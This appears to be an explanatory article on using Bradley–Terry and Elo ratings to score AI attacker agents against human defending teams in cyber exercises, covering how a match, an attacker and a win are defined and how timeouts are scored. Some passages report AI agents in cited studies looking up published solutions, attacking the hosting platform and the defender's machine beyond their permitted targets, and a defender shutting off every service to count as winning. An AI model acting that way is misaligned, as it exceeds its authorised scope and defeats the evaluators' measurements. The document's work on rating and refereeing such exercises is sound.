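# Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings for AI attackers against human defenders in cyber exercises

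## How paired-comparison ratings work, and what changes with two pools

A paired-comparison rating is a number that estimates the strength of a player, team or product from contests between two of them at a time. Chess federations rate players this way, as do leaderboards that rank chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Most of these ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that one participant beats another, or the Elo system, a rule for adjusting ratings after each result. The same methods can rate participants in a cyber exercise, where attackers try to break into a practice network (a range) and a defending team tries to stop them.

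AI agents have begun to take part in these exercises. In November 2026 NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought them into Crossed Swords, its training exercise for offensive operations, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. An organiser who sets several AI attackers against several human teams will want to know which attackers are the most dangerous and which teams held up best. The obvious measure is the share of matches that each participant won, a match being one contest between one attacker and one defending team on one range, under stated rules and a time limit. But that share mixes a participant's own strength with the strength of whoever it happened to meet. An invented exercise with two attackers and two teams, North and South, makes the trouble visible:

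| Pairing | Matches | Attacker wins | Odds of an attacker win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 v North | 12 | 8 | 2 to 1 |
| Attacker 2 v North | 12 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Attacker 2 v South | 12 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Attacker 1 v South | 0 | – | – |

Attacker 1 has won 67% of its matches and Attacker 2 only 54%. Yet against North, the one team that both have met, Attacker 2 did better. Its overall figure is lower because half of its matches were against South, a much harder team. (Twelve matches per pairing is more than a live exercise is likely to provide, and even then the difference between 8 and 10 wins could easily be chance. The numbers are there for easy arithmetic.)

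The problem goes away if every attacker meets every defender equally often. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used such a schedule with AI on both sides: each of three language models tried to manipulate each of the three into unsafe output, with 105 battles per pairing. The defences of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 25, 30 and 53 of 315 battles, respectively. These counts are directly comparable because all three models faced the same opposition. Human teams cannot play 945 battles, and live exercises are far less even. Anthropic entered its model Claude as a defender in an eight-hour qualifier for a US student competition in February 2025, and it placed 10th of 28 teams. A rating can correct for which opponents a team faced but not for how hard they tried, and Anthropic reports that the attackers went after Claude less aggressively than they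 went after the human teams.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

In the Bradley–Terry model each participant i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is i's share of the two strengths together:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A participant of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are 3 to 1, which is simply the ratio of the strengths. Taking natural logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. With λᵢ = ln πᵢ,

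log-odds that i beats j = λᵢ − λⱼ

and the probability comes back as 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)). The λ's are the ratings. A difference of zero means an even match, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The formula suits an incomplete schedule because odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If i is a 2-to-1 favourite over j, and j is a 3-to-1 favourite over k, then i is a 6-to-1 favourite over k, whether or not the two have ever met. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many arguments for the formula. One of them, which they credit to a 1955 paper by Good, derives it from this multiplication rule alone. But the rule is an assumption about the contests, and it can fail. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats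 one rival and loses to the other, so no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 5 to every λ leaves every probability unchanged. Whoever fits the model must therefore choose the zero point by convention. Fang and colleagues mention the usual choices, which are to make the ratings sum to zero or to set one chosen participant's rating to zero.

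### Elo points

Few people think in natural logarithms, and most published ratings use the chess scale instead. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, Elo points. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates AI-designed artifacts by playing them against each other, states the conversion exactly: rating = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × λ. The 1000 is a cosmetic offset. In terms of the ratings R themselves,

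P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

A 100-point lead gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

Scaling conventions differ enough between leaderboards to cause mistakes. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1000. Applied literally to natural-log coefficients, this would stretch the scale, so a 400-point lead would mean odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning. Anyone reading a table of "Elo" ratings for a cyber exercise needs to know the win probability for a 100-point gap before interpreting them.

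### Updating after each match, or fitting all matches at once

The Elo system keeps a running rating for each participant and corrects it after every result. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, write the rule in this form:

new Rᵢ = old Rᵢ + K × (S − p)
new Rⱼ = old Rⱼ − K × (S − p)

Here S is the result, 1 if i won and 0 if i lost, and p is the probability that i wins, based on the ratings before the match. The organiser chooses K, the K-factor, which sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose K is 32 and i leads by 100 points, so that p is 0.64. A win raises i's rating by 11.5 points (32 × 0.36), while a loss lowers it by 20.5 (32 × 0.64), because a win was more likely. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

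Bradley–Terry ratings are usually estimated from all the matches at once by ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each match is one row of data, with a column for every participant. For a match between i and j, the row has +1 in i's column, −1 in j's, and 0 elsewhere, and the outcome is 1 if i won. The ratings λ are the regression coefficients that make the observed results most probable.

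Király and Qian show how closely the methods are related. For a single match, the slope of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed result) with respect to i's rating is S − p, the same discrepancy that appears in the Elo rule. An Elo update is therefore one small step in the direction that increases the log-likelihood of one match, and it is not revisited. The full fit repeats such steps over the whole record until no step increases the log-likelihood further. Each participant's actual number of wins then equals the number that the fitted ratings predict. Unlike the fitted ratings, Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches.

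Which version suits an exercise depends partly on whether the participants change. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle rate language models that play games against each other. It explains that they periodically refit a Bradley–Terry model because a pinned version of a language model has fixed weights, and it contrasts this with sites for human players such as Lichess, whose running ratings follow changes in skill. In a cyber exercise, the attacking model may stay frozen throughout while the human defenders learn from each intrusion.

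Neither version needs the formula to be exactly true to be useful. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested Bradley–Terry on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and chatbot comparisons, and rejected it for all eight. Elo or one of its close relatives still predicted results best in every set except the card game Hearthstone, ahead of more flexible systems that allow for rock–paper–scissors patterns. They suggest that when there are few games per player, a flexible system loses more accuracy from estimating extra unknowns than it gains from being more realistic. But their sparse datasets averaged between about 39 and 201 games per player, while a defending team in a cyber exercise may play five. The finding is a good reason to prefer a simple model for these exercises, but it gives little indication of how well that model will predict their results.

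### A short history

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model in 1927. It uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, and the two models usually give very similar results. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley–Terry formula for chess tournaments in a paper that Fang and colleagues date to 1929 and Hamilton and colleagues to 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Arpad Elo later devised his updating rule for chess, and official chess rankings have used it since the 1960s. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, an academic research group's leaderboard for language models, first listed Elo ratings in May 2023, with vicuna-13b at 1169 and koala-13b at 1082. That 87-point gap means a 62% chance that a voter would prefer vicuna-13b's answer.

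### Two pools

In chess and on the chatbot leaderboards any participant can meet any other. In an exercise of AI attackers against human teams, every match pairs a member of one pool with a member of the other, and the model needs a small change:

log-odds of an attacker win = μ + a − d

The attacker ratings a and the defender ratings d each average zero within their own pool. The third term, μ, is the attacker advantage, which is the log-odds that the average attacker beats the average defender on a given range under given rules. A longer time limit or a range with more vulnerabilities would raise μ even if neither side's skill changed. In the regression, μ is the constant term, each attacker's column holds +1 for its own matches, and each defending team's column holds −1 for its own.

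The invented exercise is small enough to solve by hand. Both attackers met North, so North's rating and μ cancel when one subtracts the log-odds of those two pairings: a₂ − a₁ = ln 5 − ln 2 = 0.92, or 159 Elo points. Attacker 2 met both teams, which gives d(South) − d(North) = ln 5 − ln(1/3) = 2.71, or 470 points. Centring each pool on zero and solving for μ gives:

| Quantity | Log-odds | Elo points |
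|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | −0.46 | −80 |
| Attacker 2 | +0.46 | +80 |
| North | −1.35 | −235 |
| South | +1.35 | +235 |
| Attacker advantage μ | −0.20 | −35 |

Attacker 2 now ranks above Attacker 1, the reverse of their order by win rate. An average attacker would beat an average team about 45% of the time. For the one pairing nobody played, Attacker 1 against South, the sum is −35 − 80 − 235 = −350 points, or a 12% chance that the attacker wins. That forecast depends entirely on the multiplication rule, which these results can't test because the model can match three pairings in a single chain exactly. If Attacker 1 had also played South, the four results might have been inconsistent with the rule, and the size of the inconsistency would have helped show how well the model fits.

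Elo updates work as before, except that p now comes from μ + a − d. With K = 32, Attacker 1 would gain 28 points by beating South, and South would lose 28. If Attacker 1 lost, as expected, its rating would fall by only 4.

The equation has precedents. Király and Qian include a term of the same kind for home advantage in football, and the equation has the same form as the Rasch model of educational testing, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Football teams swap venues, so their home and away results help separate each team's strength from the advantage of the ground. The cyber exercises are unusual because the AIs only attack and the human teams only defend, so attackers can be compared only through the teams they have faced, and teams only through the attackers they have faced. Each rating is a distance from the average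 of its own pool, and the two jobs differ, so a defender at +80 is not the equal of an attacker at +80.

### Use so far

As of November 2026, no published live exercise appears to have rated AI attackers against human defenders in this way. In the nearest precedent, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), the roles are reversed, and human players try to make language models say a forbidden phrase in a text game. The log-odds that the player wins are the player's score minus the model's score minus a score for the prompt, which sets the target phrase. Scoring models and prompts separately requires much less data than scoring every combination, since ten models and twenty prompts make 200 combinations but need only 30 scores. The prompt corresponds to the range in a cyber exercise, which makes every match on it harder or easier. However, *RedTeam Arena* had thousands of players, and a round of a word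 game costs almost nothing compared with a day on a range.

Work closer to cyber defence has reported its results in other ways. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) put human defenders against an AI attacker, but in a simulated network of six nodes over 40 rounds. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) staged 23 matches in which AI teams both attacked and defended, and listed wins, draws and points; 12 matches were draws. In a live student competition in 2026, a defending team made up only of Anthropic's AI agents finished seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Two attackers working with their own AI agents took on that team, while their colleagues attacked the students. If they kept strictly to that division, nobody could rate the AI-assisted attackers against the students, even with a complete record of the matches, because no chain of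 opponents would connect the two groups.

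## Deciding what counts as a match and who is being rated

The two-pool model uses a table with one row per match, listing the attacker, the defending team, the range and the winner. To fill it in, an organiser has to decide whether two runs of the same language model with different tools count as the same attacker, and whether an attacker that breaks into one machine but not the one it was targeting has won. Choices like these can move ratings by hundreds of points, so the organiser needs to make them before play begins, when nobody knows whom they will favour.

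### What makes an attacker

The attacker being rated is a model together with its scaffold (the software that passes it observations and carries out its commands), instructions, hacking tools, compute budget and sometimes a human operator. In the matches reported in *Cybersecurity AI*, agents had trouble opening a remote shell with one standard tool, and people stepped in to steer them towards another method. Rate limits on model queries also slowed the agents down. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), when sessions ran past eight hours, the scaffold began summarising the earlier history to save space. The summaries dropped stolen credentials, and the attacker went back to machines it had already scanned. The same model would have been a stronger attacker with a better way of keeping notes.

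The attacker being rated is therefore the whole package of model version, scaffold, tools, instructions, budget and permitted human help, and changing any of these makes a new attacker. The rule on human help needs exact wording. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, when an agent paused to wait for instructions, the operators sent only the message "continue" and gave no tactical advice. Every operator can apply that rule in the same way, unlike a rule such as "help the agent if it gets stuck".

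The details of a match have to be recorded when it takes place. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform on which an attacking program and a defending program compete over a chatbot that holds planted secrets. The platform did not record which model served as the chatbot, so they had to work it out afterwards by comparing request logs with the times of the runs. For two of the four models, the identification rests on a single run.

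### Separating the model from its tools

An organiser may want to know how much of an attacker's strength comes from the model and how much from the tooling. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose. Each side can have several components, and its strength is the sum of their ratings. Applied to the attackers in a two-pool exercise, a becomes m + t, a model part plus a toolkit part:

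log-odds of an attacker win = μ + m + t − d

Suppose that two models and two toolkits face the same team on the same range, with these invented results:

| Combination | Matches | Attacker wins | Odds of an attacker win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, toolkit 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 to 1 |
| Model A, toolkit 2 | 12 | 9 | 3 to 1 |
| Model B, toolkit 1 | 12 | 8 | 2 to 1 |
| Model B, toolkit 2 | 0 | – | – |

Toolkit 2 raises an attacker's rating by ln 3, or 191 Elo points, compared with toolkit 1. Model B raises it by ln 2, or 120 points, compared with model A. The formula then predicts odds of 6 to 1, an 86% chance of winning, for model B with toolkit 2, a combination that has not played.

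The estimate depends on model A having used both toolkits. If A had used only toolkit 1 and B only toolkit 2, the matches would show which package was stronger, but not how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the toolkit. In general, a chain of shared toolkits must link every model to every other. Software may print separate ratings without such a chain if it penalizes large coefficients, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do, partly to guarantee a single solution. In the example above, a penalty on squared coefficients would split each package's rating equally between model and toolkit, regardless of how much each contributed.

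Adding the two parts also assumes that a toolkit helps every model equally. Shen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They tested two defences, a minimal one-question filter and a three-stage classifier, each with a large model and with one roughly forty times smaller. On the most vulnerable chatbot, the attacker succeeded against the minimal filter in 63% of rounds with the large model and 70% with the small one. It never succeeded against the three-stage classifier with either model. The choice of defence mattered far more than the choice of model, which made a visible difference only when the defence was weak. However, each figure comes from one run of thirty rounds, and three runs of another pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

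When only the models are being rated, it is simpler to give them all the same tools. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used the same attacking agent for every model in its cyber-range tests. The model alias1 had a 50% success rate, compared with 30% for its predecessor, alias0. The comparison is fair for that agent, though another agent might have suited alias0 better.

### What makes a defender

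Human teams change too. Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, a British-led military exercise in February, used joint international teams and required participants to keep their response centres running around the clock, according to ArmyInform's *UAF team took second place at international cyber exercises in Singapore* (2026). A rating earned there applies to a particular roster rather than to the country or unit the team is named after, which may send different people the next year. The people defending can also change between shifts. If one attacker mostly meets the night shift and another the day shift, their results are not comparable, even though both are recorded against the same team. The organiser can rate the shifts separately, with half as many matches for each, or spread each attacker's matches across them.

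Tools can also change in the middle of an exercise. The software company Elastic supplied the defenders' monitoring system at Defence Cyber Marvel. *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, by Elastic employee Garside, explains that the organisers at first let the product raise alarms but not block anything. They allowed its full capability only towards the end, after the attackers had gained a strong foothold. A change like this makes attacks harder against every team at once, and a separate μ for the matches before and after it would account for the average effect, but not for differences between teams. Training on the software was optional, and Garside says that the teams that took it started much faster. Although this is a vendor's impression of its own course, a team's preparation is part of the defender being rated, as is any AI assistant that the team uses.

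### What counts as winning

The study by the security company Alias Robotics and its academic partners, *Cybersecurity AI*, shows how much depends on the definition of success. In each of its 23 matches, two AI teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team defended its own machine and attacked the other's for 15 minutes, using one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. That gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The researchers compared the rate at which attackers got in with the success rate of defenders under three definitions:

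| What counted as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate | p-value against initial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defence: patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Defence: patched, and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defence: patched, kept services available, and suffered no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal. Defence looks clearly stronger if any patch counts. Under the strictest definition, attack is ahead, though the difference could be chance. The 95% interval for that comparison runs from a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack, so these results don't show that the two sides were equal either.

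These definitions cannot serve directly as match results, because both sides can meet theirs in the same match. In several matches, a team patched a vulnerability and the other team still got in. A rating needs a single question with one answer, such as whether the attacker reached a stated objective in time. The rating also depends heavily on which objective is chosen. Of the 46 attacks, 13 gained initial access, six captured a user flag (a planted string that proves access to an ordinary account) and one captured the root flag, which proves full control. If all remaining attempts count as defender wins, the same agents have an attacker advantage μ of about −160 Elo points with initial access as the objective, −330 with the user flag and −660 with the root flag.

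Hack The Box, the company that hosted the matches, decided winners by points, which often had little to do with attacks. Only three of the 11 decided matches involved a captured flag. In one of the others, neither team broke in, found a vulnerability or patched one, yet one team won by 40 points to 0 because more of its services had stayed up. Some attackers extracted credentials or reached databases but scored nothing because they had not captured a flag. Shen and colleagues had a related problem: their platform had no settled way to count rounds in which the chatbot leaked something other than the attacker's declared objective, and the reported score of one thirty-round battle added up to only 27. They now require attackers to declare their objective before the battle, and they count other leaks separately.

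The objective also needs a condition on availability, or a team can win by switching everything off. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI defenders on a simulated company network of 30 machines. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags. With defenders on every machine, it captured none, which counts as a 100% success for the defence, but the defenders' firewall rules had made every server unreachable. Treating a shutdown as a loss for the team would discourage this, but it would also raise the rating of an attacker that may have done nothing. It is better to have referees check the services during play, order a team to restore whatever it has closed, and declare a forfeit only if it refuses.

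### Why an exercise score is not a match result

Large exercises already produce scores that could be fed into the model. Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 brought together more than 2,500 people from 29 countries in 36 teams, according to the UK Government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore*, while Garside counts up to 40 defending teams. Referees known as the White Team monitored each team and scored it on how well it kept its systems available, detected attacks, reported incidents and restored what the attackers had damaged.

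A total of this kind suits training, where a clear incident report is worth rewarding. But it isn't a result against a particular opponent, because it combines everything that happened to a team over five days, whichever attackers were responsible. A team that few attackers troubled could keep high marks for availability without being good at defense. There is also no natural threshold for counting a total as a win. If the threshold were the median score, half the teams would win even if attackers had overrun all of them.

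The events behind a team's total score are more useful than the total. Suppose an attacker has six hours to copy a marked file from a named server belonging to one team. The referee records whether and when it succeeded as the match result. The team can still earn points for its reports, and the organiser can publish both the points and the match results. If several attackers work on the same network at once, one may use a way in that another opened, so each match needs its own copy of the network or its own time slot.

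### Who stopped the attack

An attack can fail without any help from the defender, so Shen and colleagues record which of four things ended each round: the defence refused the attacker's message, the defence altered the chatbot's reply, the chatbot refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. Their defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing, and their attributed defence rate counts only the rounds that the defence itself blocked or filtered. In one thirty-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed defence rate of 0.000, because the chatbot refused all thirty attacks by itself. A second run with a different chatbot gave the same result.

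A network's existing protections can also make a weak defender look as good as a strong one. In one scenario from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues defended a military exercise network of about 15 machines, first with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with a smaller model, alias2-mini. The attacker took no machines in either run, so a table of wins and losses would show the same result for both defenders. The Opus defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place on the range, had kept the attacker out.

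Organisers can guard against this by running each attacker on the undefended range first. If an attacker never wins there within the time limit, its matches will reveal little about any team on that range, and the organiser should choose an easier range or allow more time. The two-pool model can include the undefended runs by treating the empty range as another defender, with its own rating d₀, which is left out of the human teams' average. Say an attacker wins 9 of 12 undefended runs but only 4 of 12 matches against North. Its odds of winning fall from 3:1 to 1:2, a factor of 6, so North's rating is 311 points above the empty range's, and that difference is North's own contribution. Undefended runs need no human team, so organisers can do many of them before the exercise.

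Runs without a defender must have the same time limit as the matches. In the military scenario, the undefended attacker eventually took all 15 machines, but only after about 48 hours spread over several sessions. In the first session, which lasted four hours and ten minutes, it took 3. The attacker took none in the run against alias2-mini, which lasted four hours and 39 minutes, so the fair comparison is 3 machines against none rather than 15 against none.

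One undefended run is also too few. On a second network, the attacker took 6 of 13 machines in its first undefended session, 11 in its second, and 6 with Opus defending. The reported 45% reduction compares the defended run with the second undefended session. Compared with the first, there is no reduction, although workstation crashes had kept the attacker from a full takeover in that session. The Opus defender did slow the attack considerably. What an attacker learned in these runs must not carry over into the matches. Shen and colleagues cleared their attacker's stored strategies before each new pairing, and an organiser should do the same with any notes an attacker has saved about the range.

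Undefended runs show how much a team contributes on average, but not why a particular match ended as it did. Referees therefore need to record the reason: the team kept the attacker out, the team found and removed it, the range's existing protections stopped it, the attacker gave up or ran out of budget, or the attacker won. *Cybersecurity AI* found that some failed attacks were hard to classify, partly because Hack The Box supplied no list of the vulnerabilities on its machines. An organiser who builds the range can keep such a list and log which weaknesses the team closed and which the attacker tried.

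Dropping every match in which the defending team did nothing visible would be a mistake, because the team may have won by its preparation. The Opus defender on the military network added 17 firewall rules in the half-hour before the attack began, and an attacker that gives up because of such rules looks much like one that gives up unprompted. It is safer to keep the result, record the cause in a separate column, and publish the attributed defence rate beside the rating.

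### When a match does not count

If the range fails during a match, the match should be left out of the ratings and the same pair should play again on a fresh copy. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of ten runs by one attacker on a commercial practice network ended with at most one flag out of 27, because connections dropped or tools froze. Counting those runs as defeats would lower the attacker's rating because of technical faults. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports only the best of the ten runs, which overstates the attacker's skill.

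A breach of the rules by one side should instead count as a defeat for that side. Another attacker on the same network appeared to capture 19 flags, until the researchers found that it had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14. In other runs, attackers that could not reach their intended targets attacked the platform hosting the range and the defender's own machine. So breaches may be most common when an attacker is losing, and voiding those matches would inflate its rating. If an attacker that should win 6 of 12 matches leaves the permitted area in three of its six defeats, and the referee voids those three, its record becomes 6 wins from 9. Its odds rise from even to 2 to 1, and it gains 120 Elo points by breaking the rules. The exception is a breach that results from the organiser's own mistake, as when one attacker found the defender's instructions, including administrator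 passwords, on a computer that the two agents shared.

The regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), exclude unplayed games but rate any game in which both players have made a move, regardless of the score, except in cases of force majeure or where the fair-play rules require otherwise. A cyber exercise could similarly start counting a match once the team has confirmed that its consoles work and the attacker has sent its first traffic to a permitted target. After that, only faults on a published list would void the match.

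Such a list has to exist before anyone knows the results, because the cause of a fault is often open to argument. A server may crash because the range is unreliable or because of the attack. A lost connection may come from a broken cable or from the team's own firewall. The alias2-mini defender on the second network locked itself out after four hours by changing its login settings, which was a defensive error, not a range fault. If officials know the score when they decide such cases, they can void a favourite's defeats and keep its victories without meaning to cheat. Someone who sees the range's health logs but not the score should decide, and the organiser should publish the number of void matches for each attacker and each team.

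## Handling timeouts, stalemates and partial successes

A draw in a cyber exercise usually means that the match reached the organiser's time limit, whereas a draw in chess usually means that neither player could beat the other. The organiser may set a limit of six hours because the referees can't stay longer, and a few more hours might have produced a winner. An unfinished match can also be a much better result for one side than for the other. For example, an attacker has done well if it is still undetected inside the network and one step from the target server, and a defending team has done well if it only had to protect the server until the evening.

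If the rules say that a team wins by holding out, every timeout is a defender win and there are no draws. Draws arise when the team has a goal of its own, such as finding and removing the intruder. Suppose that two attackers each play 12 matches under such rules, against equally strong teams. The fast attacker reaches its objective 5 times, the teams remove it 5 times, and 2 matches time out. The slow attacker has 3 wins, 1 loss and 8 timeouts. Who is ahead depends on what a timeout is worth:

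| A timeout counts as | Fast attacker's score | Slow attacker's score | Leader, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defender win | 42% | 25% | Fast by 132 |
| Half a win each | 50% | 58% | Slow by 58 |
| Nothing (match dropped) | 50% | 75% | Slow by 191 |
| An attacker win | 58% | 92% | Slow by 358 |

The slow attacker leads as soon as a timeout is worth more than a third of a win. The first row compares how often the attackers reach the objective in time, and the last row compares how often they avoid removal. Dropping the timeouts estimates how often each attacker would win if timed-out matches were replayed until one side won. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) derives this interpretation from nineteenth-century chess, where players replayed drawn games. If a player wins with probability p and draws with probability d, the chance of winning eventually is p / (1 − d), the same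 as the share of wins among decided games. Replays are rarely practical in an exercise, so this estimate is hypothetical.

None of these leads is firmly established. The fast attacker's lead of 132 points has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 154, and the slow attacker's lead of 191 points has a standard error of about 229. The difference in timeouts, 2 of 12 against 8 of 12, is better supported, at 2.3 standard errors on the log-odds scale, so these matches are better evidence of how the two attackers work than of which is stronger.

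### Half a win each

Most rating systems give each side half a win for a draw. Plomecka and colleagues do this on their leaderboard for game-playing language models, without estimating anything separately for ties. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena's convention of splitting a tied comparison into two rows of data, a win and a loss, each with a weight of one half. The weights are easy to forget, but without them every timeout would count as two matches, and the slow attacker's score would fall from 58% to 55%.

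The package documentation *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) calls half-wins "crude but simple", though in its examples the results are very close to those of more elaborate models once the scale is adjusted. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, similarly say that half-wins break the model's assumption that every match has one of two results, but can work well for estimating strengths, as opposed to the probabilities of particular results.

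It also carries a hidden assumption about how common draws are. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which model of draws the Elo rule is consistent with when it awards half-points. If p is the usual Elo expectation, the probabilities are:

win: p²
draw: 2p(1 − p)
loss: (1 − p)²

Counting a timeout as half a win treats each match as two separate games, both of which a player must take to win the match. Two equal opponents would then draw half of their matches. An exercise in which 10% or 90% of matches time out doesn't fit that pattern, so half-win ratings shouldn't be used to forecast timeouts there.

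Half-wins also inflate the standard error. Ordinary logistic regression software calculates it as if every match ended in a win or a loss. A draw falls in the middle, so results with many draws vary less than this calculation implies. For equal opponents who draw half the time, the variance of a single result is 1/8 instead of 1/4, and the software's standard error is 41% too large. The gap is wider for the slow attacker, whose half-win rating would have a standard error of about 102 points, while the actual spread of its results implies about 57.

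One remedy is to calculate the error from that spread, which many packages offer as a "robust" standard error. Another is the bootstrap, which refits the ratings to many random resamples of the matches and measures how much the ratings vary. Plomecka and colleagues use 500 resamples for their leaderboard. Either method gives a better idea of how stable the half-win rating is, but neither shows whether half a win is the right value for a timeout.

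### Giving draws their own probability

The alternative is to treat a draw as a third outcome. Davidson's model, published in 1970, adds one number to the Bradley–Terry formula, the tie parameter ν:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))
P(j wins) = πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))
P(draw) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

With strengths of 4 and 1 and ν = 1, the square root is 2 and the denominator is 7, so the probabilities are 4/7 for a win, 2/7 for a draw and 1/7 for a loss. Draws are most likely between equally strong opponents, and setting ν = 0 recovers the original formula. In the two-pool model, with s = μ + a − d, the probabilities of an attacker win, a draw and an attacker loss are in the ratio e^(s/2) : ν : e^(−s/2), and μ now describes only matches that one side won.

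Edwards objects that, for a single pair of players, this model sets the strength ratio to wins divided by losses, however many games they draw. A record of 48 wins and 24 losses gives a ratio of 2. A record of 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws earns the same number of points if a draw counts as half, but gives a ratio of 4. Many people would expect the 32 draws to bring the players' estimated strengths closer together. Edwards prefers to estimate the strengths first, consistently with half-point scoring, and then estimate how often draws occur.

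With more than two participants, draws do affect Davidson's ratings. Butler and Whelan explain that the fitted model reproduces each participant's points, counting a draw as half a point, but reproduces only the total number of draws. If every pair meets equally often, the ranking is therefore the same as when each draw counts as half a win. Fitted to the invented exercise, with the teams treated as one opponent, the model rates the slow attacker 101 points above the fast one. It also predicts about five timeouts for each attacker, although the fast one had two and the slow one eight.

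Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has a threshold instead. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain it in terms of a judge who cannot tell two chatbots apart when the difference between them is below some amount η, and so declares a tie. In a cyber exercise, one side has to outperform the other by at least η to finish the match before time runs out:

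P(attacker wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − η))
P(defender wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(s + η))

The remaining probability is that of a draw. This model gives the same probabilities of a win (4/7), draw (2/7) and loss (1/7) with a lead of 181 points and a threshold of 131. The lead is 241 points under Davidson's model, and 159 if draws count as half-wins. So readers can't interpret a published gap between two attackers, or compare it with a gap from another exercise, without knowing how the organiser handled draws.

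### When timeouts depend on who is playing, or where

A single tie parameter treats all participants as equally prone to draws. Butler and Whelan cite a 1990 finding by Joe that some chess players draw more often than others, even after allowing for the strength of their opponents. They describe a version of Davidson's model in which each participant has its own νᵢ, and √(νᵢνⱼ) replaces ν. The fitted model then matches each participant's draws and points, and therefore its wins. In the invented exercise, this puts the slow attacker 191 points ahead, the same lead as if the timeouts had been dropped, because the extra parameters absorb any information about strength that the timeouts could have provided.

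Ameli and colleagues found that models with a single tie parameter misjudged the frequency of ties on Chatbot Arena by more than 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. But Chatbot Arena had collected over two million votes, enough to estimate many extra parameters. With only 40 matches, the same models would mostly fit random variation.

Draws may also depend on how strong both sides are. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, replaces the fixed tie parameter with one that changes with the average strength of the two players:

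ν = e^(β₀ + β₁ × average strength)

A positive β₁ means that strong pairs draw more often than weak pairs. In 24,888 games from the US Chess Open, Glickman estimates β₁ at 0.12. Two average players then draw 24% of the time, and two players who are each 2 units of log-odds (347 points) stronger draw 28%. (The paper gives 49% for the stronger pair, but that doesn't follow from its own formula.)

The effect is far larger in correspondence chess, where players may consult chess engines. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), Glickman fits the model to 392,658 games and obtains a draw rate of 42% for two players rated 1500 and 95% for two rated 2500. The federation considered the resulting ratings too volatile and too high at the top, and adopted settings that imply draw rates of 60% and 80% instead.

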